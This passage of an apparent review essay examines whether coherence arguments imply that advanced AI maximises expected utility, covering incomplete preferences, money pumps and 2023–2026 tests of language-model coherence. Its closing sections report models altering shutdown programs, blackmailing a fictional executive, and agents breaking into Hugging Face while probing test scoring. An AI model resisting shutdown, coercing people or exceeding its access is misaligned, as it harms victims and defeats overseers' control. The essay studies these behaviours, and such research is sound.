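Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants, not only on whether an observer can invent a set of wants that fits its actions.

Her best example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It accepts a basic membership at $5 a week, then pays $2 more for a better one that adds morning classes. Finally, it takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, so she would have been better off with the basic membership. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really has separate tendencies to get the user a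 membership, to get her a better one and to save her money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then its behaviour sacrifices something it values, and it has a reason to change.

Grace uses two parked cars, with a couple in each, to illustrate how something could have preferences apart from its behaviour. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

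Grace lists three ways the pressure toward coherence could work. The agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She thinks the result will usually resemble the starting point. If a system will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red ball and sometimes fifteen, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a preference for one intricate sequence of trades, or for something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. It will also waste less, and so pursue its original aims more effectively. Shah's twitching robot is possible, but reform is unlikely to produce it from a system that started out pursuing money or clicks.

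This seems right as far as it goes, and it answers Shah on the point that matters most, which is what we should expect rather than what is logically possible. But Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make Allais's choices, so hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure have not made us coherent. (She adds that computers have quickly done many things that evolution did slowly.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that something like the following must meet before an agent reforms itself:

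- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences that it has no easy way to inspect.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- It responds to the loss by becoming coherent. It might instead decide that losing the money was fine, since each exchange was good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

An AI system that nobody tries to exploit may never meet the second condition. A system that cannot change the preferences its developers gave it does not meet the last condition, although the developers may reform those preferences themselves. But they will want the system to serve their own preferences, which may not be coherent either.

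### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Writers often cite well-known theorems to support this claim, and he checked what each one establishes.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences obey certain axioms maximise expected utility. | They don't mention dominated strategies or losses. |
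| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms work like probabilities. | It doesn't cover preferences. |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. | They restrict beliefs, not preferences. |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities. | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive. |

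Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which he says overlooks completeness. Completeness rules out what he calls preferential gaps. Suppose someone can have a Fabergé egg or her lost wedding album, and has no preference between them. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the extra dollar, she has a preferential gap.

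Could a dealer exploit such a gap? She prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them.

| Stage | Her options | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take A, or go on to stage 2 | Go on, since she doesn't prefer A to B |
| 2 | Take B or A− | Take A−, since she doesn't prefer B to A− |

If she does this, she ends up with the egg alone when she could have had the egg and a dollar. But nothing forces her to. Thornley suggests that she follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having passed up the egg and the dollar, she won't take the egg alone, so she takes the album. She avoids the loss, and her preferences are as incomplete as before.

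Following the rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming and plans ahead. She wouldn't have gone on to stage 2 if everything there were worse than A, so if the rule forbids one option at stage 2, it leaves another that is not worse than A. She can't prefer the forbidden option to the remaining one, because the forbidden option is worse than A, and by transitivity the remaining one would then be worse than A too.

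Grace's buyer of red balls may be in a similar position. If he swaps fifteen blue balls for a red one and then swaps it for ten blue balls, he has lost five blue balls. Grace expects him to settle on a rate of about twelve blue balls for a red one. Thornley's rule would let him keep the gap between fifteen and ten, as long as he remembers that he once turned down fifteen blue balls.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to derive expected utility theory from the losses that agents can incur by violating its axioms. He requires a money pump to work even on agents who know in advance what choices they will face. He gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but Thornley notes that his arguments for the last three assume completeness. A successful defence of incomplete preferences would therefore weaken much of the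 case for the other axioms too.

Gustafsson accepts that agents could remember what they turned down, but he rejects rules like Thornley's. He thinks the woman has no reason to exclude A− at stage 2, because A is no longer available and A− is not worse than any option that is. This relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, that the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley replies that even if this is a rule of rationality, the coherence argument needs a prediction that advanced AI systems will ignore what they turned down. They might well take it into account, since remembering it protects them. He is right to separate the two claims, which differ in the same way as the normative and descriptive readings of expected utility in economics.

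### Replies in the comments

In the long discussion of Thornley's post, several readers disliked the title because the theorems he lists are real and concern coherence in some sense. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, as long as they don't claim that a theorem shows agents must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies.

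One critic proposed to exploit an agent by swapping goods between which it had no preference, in whichever direction helped him. He didn't expect the agent to object, but an agent can lack a preference between two goods and still refuse a swap that completes a losing sequence.

Charlie Steiner argued that someone who has passed up the egg for the album will from then on refuse anything worse than the egg, as she would if she valued the album at least as highly as the egg. As she makes more such choices, she will look more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepted that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. Even if Steiner is right, an observer could not predict which preferences the agent would appear to have, because they would depend on the order in which its options came up.

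The rule also needed correcting. Suppose someone turns down $10 for a lottery ticket that pays either $30 or $1, and wins $1. If a dealer then offers her $9 for her $1, the original rule forbids the trade, because $9 is less than the $10 she turned down. Thornley agreed that this was silly and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

Another commenter proposed a way to exploit an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. Offered A or C, the agent may take C, then pay a penny to swap it for B and another penny to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing at the start. Thornley replied that an agent who knew the offers in advance would take A. But he also said that he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI systems know in advance what trades they will face. Without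 that assumption, there may be some reason to expect them to have transitive preferences. This is a substantial concession, because the proof that his rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences relies on the same assumption.

An agent might also want to make gains, not just avoid losses. Suppose the woman has the egg, and she can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. She would then refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* raises the general objection that systems under pressure to perform well have an obvious reason not to pass up guaranteed gains. Thornley points out this flaw in Wentworth's rule, but his own rule, as worded, doesn't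 prevent the same loss, because it applies only to options the agent has already turned down. To be sure of the dollar, she has to compare whole plans at the start and discard any that is worse than another. She can do this even with incomplete preferences, since she prefers ending with the egg and a dollar to keeping just the egg.

One critic challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that had incomplete preferences but didn't seem very dumb. Another commenter suggested a system for which comparing every option with every other would take too many resources, one that imitates human preferences, including their gaps, and one that always takes a default option in unfamiliar situations. These suggestions are plausible, but nobody in the discussion showed that such a system could compete with one that maximises.

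In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid exploitation. He concluded that the argument fails, though his view of money pumps differed somewhat from Thornley's. He thought the way it fails helps show how we should model advanced systems. Even if the argument fails, the model may still be useful, because a system might be close to a maximiser for other reasons, such as its training.

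Thornley has since tried to use incomplete preferences. Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner because it prefers a year of games to none. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, while keeping ordinary preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent could still be useful, and would have no reason to sacrifice anything to stay on. If advanced agents inevitably came to have complete preferences, this safeguard would eventually disappear, so the dispute about completeness matters in practice to designers.

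### Must a rational agent obey independence?

The dispute has recently turned to independence, the axiom economists had been most willing to give up. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection to treating independence as a requirement of rationality is that it conflicts with some seemingly rational preferences, including those in the Allais paradox. Defenders reply that people with those preferences can make choices that guarantee they lose money.

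Suppose Emma prefers A to B and D to C in Allais's example, where one of a hundred tickets decides the prize. She starts with C and pays a dealer a franc to swap it for D. The dealer has told her before the draw that she will learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven, and can then swap again. If her ticket is between 12 and 100, both options pay nothing. If it is among the first eleven, C pays 100 million francs for certain and D gives her ten chances in eleven of 500 million. Suppose she would then prefer the certain 100 million, so she pays another franc to swap back to C. Either way, she gets what C would have paid, minus the one or two francs she spent on swaps.

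If Emma would instead prefer the gamble after learning that her ticket is among the first eleven, the dealer can start her with B and do the same with A and B. Yudkowsky described this kind of behaviour as paying a cent to throw a switch and then another to throw it back.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that Emma can avoid the loss without obeying the axiom. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two assumptions about choices made in stages. One is dynamic consistency, that people carry out their plans. The other is consequentialism, which here means that people choose only by what is still possible. Emma can give up consequentialism. If she decides on D at the start and sticks to it whatever she learns, she never pays to swap back. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990.

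Emma could also predict that she would swap back, and so decline to pay for D. The essay at first presented this "sophisticated" way of choosing as equally safe. But Thornley pointed out that people who choose this way sometimes have to settle for a plan worse than another they could have followed, which counts as a money pump on the usual definition. The author accepted the correction.

Thornley also repeated Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. When Emma learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she prefers the certain 100 million. If she keeps the gamble, either she is acting against that preference or she has changed her preferences, which doesn't defend the old ones. Thornley's rule for gaps requires less of an agent, because the woman who takes the album doesn't prefer the egg and so isn't acting against a preference.

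The essay answered that a resolute agent's preference was always about the whole plan and never changes. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar point in 2022, arguing that every argument for utility theory assumes that once we observe something, we stop caring about the possible worlds in which we would have observed something else. For example, a parent with one car to give may be indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but prefer to toss a coin. Independence rules this out, because mixing two equally good options should produce one that is just as good. If her son wins the toss, she can accept the result because her daughter had an equal chance, even though that chance is now gone.

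*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post, likewise objects that agents who still care about what might have happened don't satisfy decision-tree separability. Its author is doubtful partly because they suspect that people in the field have relied too heavily on concepts from economics.

*On The Independence Axiom* also draws on economics, citing rank-dependent utility and prospect theory as signs that the axiom is too strong, since several groups of researchers independently gave it up. Thornley objected that Quiggin, Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people choose, not how they should, though he acknowledged that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rank-dependent theory as a norm. His objection is right, since people's violations of independence don't make it a bad standard for an AI system.

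The essay's other main example comes from the physicist Ole Peters, who thinks people should maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. Suppose a bet raises someone's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. One toss gains 5% on average, but a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly be ruined. Someone who maximises long-run growth refuses the bet, and the essay presents such a person as violating independence without harm. A commenter objected that an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also refuses. The author replied that the two differ over bets that add or subtract fixed sums, where Peters's approach ignores risk. But ignoring risk is dangerous when the sums are large compared with one's wealth, so this is not a very attractive way to violate independence.

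Defenders of independence can also treat Emma as Broome treated the car owner. If winning nothing after giving up a certain 100 million would especially disappoint her, they can count that disappointment as part of the outcome, and then she has not violated the axiom. Benja Fallenstein did the same for the parent in 2012, letting her outcomes include whether she tossed a coin. Thornley agrees that disappointment can be counted this way. The essay's author objects that this approach makes the axiom unfalsifiable. One commenter proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. If people still made Allais's choices, disappointment could not be the reason. Another commenter tried the test on himself and still preferred A and D.

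## Tests of coherence in language models, 2023–2026

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are convenient subjects for tests of rational choice because an experimenter can ask the same question a thousand times in separate sessions without earlier answers affecting later ones. Since 2023, researchers have given these models many of the tests that economists devised for people, along with some new ones.

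### Twenty-five shopping trips

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices changed from round to round. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: meat and tomatoes, two risky assets, money today and money in a month, or money for the chooser and money for a stranger. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

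This kind of test checks whether any sensible utility function could have produced all the choices. Suppose meat costs 2 points and tomatoes cost 1, and a shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Then the prices swap, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. She spends 100 points each time, though the other basket would have cost only 80. So she seems to prefer the first basket in the first round and the second basket in the second. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a chain of several baskets.

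The usual score is the largest fraction of each budget at which no conflict remains. This shopper scores 0.80, and a perfectly consistent one scores 1.

| Choice between | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5 with prices restated | GPT-3.5 with eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and later | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
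| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model chose more consistently than the human subjects in the standard version of the test. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke the axiom. But the model became much less consistent when the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", or offered a choice of eleven baskets. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

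The tastes that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.5 are suspiciously alike. In all four versions of the task, the model gave the two goods almost equal weight, and it was about as willing to substitute between meat and tomatoes as between risky assets. Dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys would produce nearly the same estimates. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, for example, two-thirds of the points go to meat. Anyone who follows this rule behaves exactly as if maximising √meat + √tomatoes, and scores a perfect 1 without caring about either food. GPT-3.5's high scores therefore don't show that it had tastes, though it hasn't been shown to have followed this rule. Chen and colleagues suspected that a habit learned from training text affected the model's choices when they restated the prices. It may have fallen back on equal splits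 because they are mentioned so often in writing about dividing money.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

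They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average, the model picks each half the time. If the averages differ by half of the combined spread, it picks the better one about 69% of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the answers and tested them on others.

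The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose between each pair at random.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility directly. They estimated a utility for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. The fitting method didn't guarantee this result, because it inferred the distances between utilities from how often a model switched its choice between sure outcomes, rather than from choices between gambles, the method von Neumann and Morgenstern used.

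In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow and that some of the values are alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

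These results fit the coherence argument's prediction that more capable systems will look more like maximisers, but imitation could also explain them. Most people who write about asteroids and kayaks would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, and a larger model is better at reproducing what people would write. It would therefore give more consistent answers even without pressure to stop wasting what it values. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more similar as the models improve, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause.

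Training could also make answers orderly because developers often teach a model with a second program that gives each answer a single score, and a ranking by score can't be circular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes newer methods that don't assume preferences fit a single score, and so allow for circular human preferences. If capability alone makes models coherent, models trained by these methods should be coherent too. According to the survey, nobody had yet run the revealed-preference tests on them.

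### Permission not to choose

The two-option format forces a model to rank everything. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the countries Mazeika and colleagues had used, but let it answer on a scale. With four points and no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. With five points, including a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries.

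Khan and colleagues found that answers to other questions were also fragile. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its wording, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had checked their own results by varying the language, spelling, wording and labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But those checks kept the choice between two options, which is the feature that mattered here.

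The retest covers only one model and one sensitive subject. Developers train models to treat nationalities equally, so "No preference" could be a trained reply that hides a real leaning. Even then, it would be hard to predict behaviour from the leaning, because a system that usually has a neutral option may never act on it.

"No preference" could also mean either indifference or one of Thornley's preferential gaps. His test of adding a little to one side would help tell them apart. If a model has no preference between saving ten people in one country and ten in another, and still has none when the choice is between eleven and ten, it isn't indifferent.

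Most existing tests of completeness can't detect such gaps. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model answers, and acknowledged that a model might be decisive without being coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models choosing between investment portfolios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" when faced with a moral dilemma. It reports how often they do so but excludes those answers when ranking the models' values, so the rankings cover only the cases where the model chose a side.

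Models also seem bad at noticing gaps in other people's preferences. If we know only that Nora likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, then water, we can't tell whether she would rather have tea and water or coffee and juice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models comparisons of bundles that the stated preferences left open. The models almost never recognized that these couldn't be decided, although they got every matched comparison with a definite answer right. Putting the preferences into ordinary language didn't help. The models tended to go by the most preferred item, so they would say that Nora prefers tea and water. Because the test concerns reasoning about given preferences, a model could do badly on it whether or not its own preferences have gaps.

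Some evidence suggests that designers can build gaps in preferences into very simple systems. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button would delay their shutdown. The agents received less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life, so they learned to vary it without consistently favouring a longer one, and still collected nearly all the coins available for each length. But these agents were far simpler than a language model, and it is debatable whether choosing at random amounts to lacking a preference.

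### Preferences that do no work

An orderly ranking matters for safety mainly if it affects what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used four kinds of outcome: government policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out answers, so the original finding replicates well when the format stays the same.

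They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Each task had two prompts, one offering an outcome near the top of that model's own ranking and the other offering one near the bottom. A panel of other language models compared the two resulting pieces without knowing which prompt had produced each.

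| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, although the models could write better when told to. They wrote worse when winning would pay for something harmful, so they had not ignored the sponsor. An employee might write equally good reports for two charities that she ranks differently, so the result doesn't show that the rankings never affect behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues' museum test suggests that the rankings predict some free choices. But a chess robot resists its owner only if winning games matters enough to change its actions, and a ranking of outcomes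 doesn't show that it does.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make consistent errors, while the errors of a "hot mess" should vary.

They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. In the paper, "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

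Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model always answers B. All of its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. Under squared error, its bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 0.72/(0.48 + 0.72) = 0.6.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Their tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, and they usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

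Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Raising the amount of reasoning a model is allowed slightly reduced incoherence for most models, perhaps because it gives them more chance to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

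Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

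Part of the pattern may come from the measure itself. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and is right with probability p. Its bias² is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from 10% to 60% accuracy on a hard question therefore becomes six times as incoherent by this measure. On easy questions, a good model has already eliminated most of its occasional slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones it makes every time. This simple case doesn't explain why longer reasoning raises error-incoherence when accuracy stays about the same.

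Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They qualified this by noting that their tasks had clear and correct targets. They expect that if developers train a system on the wrong target, the resulting bias will dominate as the system improves. Economists would recognise this problem from badly designed bonus schemes, which may lead managers to do the wrong thing consistently.

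### How both findings can hold

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, but Hägele and colleagues found that this is not always true. The two results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers before testing for coherence, which removed the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot 70% of the time, a parrot over $10 70% of the time, and a kayak over $10 85% of the time. The formula for fitted utilities describes these choices almost perfectly, with the three outcomes evenly spaced and no cycle in the preferences. But if the model is asked only once to choose between the kayak and the parrot, there is a 30% chance it will pick the parrot. An agent that makes a hundred such decisions will depart from its average ranking many times, even though that ranking is consistent.

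The tasks differ too. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for one-letter choices on questions with no right answer, while Hägele and colleagues studied errors, often after long reasoning. A model could have stable opinions on the first kind of question and still act incoherently while repairing software.

The difference matters most for questions about shutdown, where a fitted average can suggest self-preservation even if the separate answers reflect no settled attitude. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, but cautioned that this doesn't show present models resisting such changes. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected was different in nearly every sample.

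### Circles, prices and bets

Tests published later in 2026 found more inconsistency than the 1% of circles would suggest. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models rank one moral violation as worse than another, using cases in which either choice violates some moral principle. It allowed for changes in a model's ranking from one answer to the next, which can produce apparent circles by themselves.

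If a model's ranking is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. No mixture of rankings could produce 80% for each. Even with allowances for changing rankings, the models' decisions often didn't fit on a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues may have found fewer circular preferences because many of their outcomes are easy to rank, whereas two moral principles may not have a common measure.

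*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported more reassuring results for investments. The models always respected stochastic dominance and largely obeyed the axioms tested. They did worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the requirement that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. (This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) The worst violations came from models that favoured an option because of its label or position. This habit is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can change which portfolio the model picks when a third option moves the others around.

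In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that act for a person by using a language model to estimate how much that person would pay for things. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. Such inconsistency could cost a user money. Suppose the model estimates that its user would pay $50 for a blue coat and $30 for a grey one. She should then pay at most $20 to exchange the grey for the blue. If the model instead estimates $35 for the exchange, a dealer could sell her the grey coat for $30 and then exchange it for $35, so she would pay $65 for a coat worth $50 to her. Because the models were estimating someone else's preferences, this is evidence against trusting such assistants to spend money, and weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves may have.

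Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested beliefs instead of preferences. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return the next day would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the answers as prices.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy the two separate bets for 0.7833 and sell the combined one for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever happens to the share, so he keeps 0.0334, or about 1.1% of the total staked on the three bets.

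The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, which gives some support to the idea that better systems are more coherent. However, irrelevant details in the prompt could multiply the profit by ten, so a model that looked coherent in one setting could look exploitable in another. Adding a news headline about the company or instructions on how to forecast also made forecasts less coherent. Questions linking two shares or several days increased the profit further.

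Beliefs can be coherent without being good, like those of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow. The bets in this experiment were also imaginary, so the models couldn't notice a loss and adjust. Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps requires an agent to remember what it turned down, which a model can't do if it answers each question in a new session. Such experiments show that the answers are exploitable, but an agent with a record of its earlier trades might do better.

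### Allais's choices put to a machine

There is less evidence about the independence axiom. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gambles modelled on those of Kahneman and Tversky. GPT-3 showed the attraction to certainty behind Allais's choices, but not some of the other human anomalies. Its training data probably included discussions of these famous gambles, so it may have been repeating the usual human answers. It is also far less capable than current systems.

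Later results weakly point the other way. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on choosing between risky assets, people gave the better of two outcomes a weight of 0.618 and GPT-3.5 gave it 0.508, where expected utility theory requires 0.5. But a rule that ignores risk and divides points between the assets in proportion to what a point buys of each would also give a weight of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery test is broader, but it measures average error, which can shrink while Allais's pattern survives, because Allais picked lotteries where the theory does especially badly.

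Random choice makes Allais's pattern harder to interpret. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) recounts how economists discovered that it can produce the common ratio effect even in someone whose preferences obey expected utility. To separate mistakes from real violations, Camerer and Harless assumed that people err equally often on each choice. Their argument fails if people err more often when the options are nearly equal in value.

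Suppose a model obeys expected utility apart from such noise, and picks 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000 in 88% of sessions. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under a standard formula for noisy choice, the model then picks a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000 in only 62% of sessions. If we pair its answers at random, it makes the typical human pair of choices 0.88 × 0.38 = 33% of the time and the opposite pair 0.12 × 0.62 = 7% of the time, an imbalance that an experimenter could easily mistake for a violation of independence.

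This problem is easy to avoid with a language model. An experimenter can ask each question several hundred times and check whether the majority answer changes. Noise of this kind brings the second figure closer to 50% but never below it, so a majority for the 20% chance would be evidence against the axiom. To rule out memorized answers, the experimenter should also use new prizes and probabilities and describe the gambles in an unfamiliar way.

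### Shutdown and blackmail

Two experiments published in 2025 seemed to show the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models altered the shutdown program so that they could finish, in some cases even though they had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In the most extreme condition, a model interfered in 97% of runs.

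The instructions conflicted, because the model was supposed to solve all the problems and also allow the machine to be shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in this experiment and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. Palisade's own later tests, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, confirmed that clear wording mattered, although some models still interfered when told not to.

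This explanation resembles Omohundro's, since his chess robot also resists shutdown only for the sake of its task. But he expected this drive whatever a system's goals were, and in this experiment one sentence about priorities removed it in three models. A maximiser whose goal included obeying shutdown instructions would also comply, so the experiment can't show whether these models maximise anything.

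In the other experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 models in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that handled the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and would shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal. Either condition alone led some models to blackmail, so a threat to survival was not necessary.

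Imitation is a serious rival explanation here as well. The scenario supplies a secret, a deadline and a villain, a combination that usually leads to blackmail in thrillers. The researchers admitted that putting the important facts so close together may have made blackmail seem expected. When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of runs, compared with 7% when it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence that it wasn't merely playing along with an obvious test, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because a model can continue a familiar story without recognising it as one. Imitated blackmail would harm its victim just as much, but it would support a different theory of when to expect blackmail.

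In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

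## How far the economic verdicts carry over to AI

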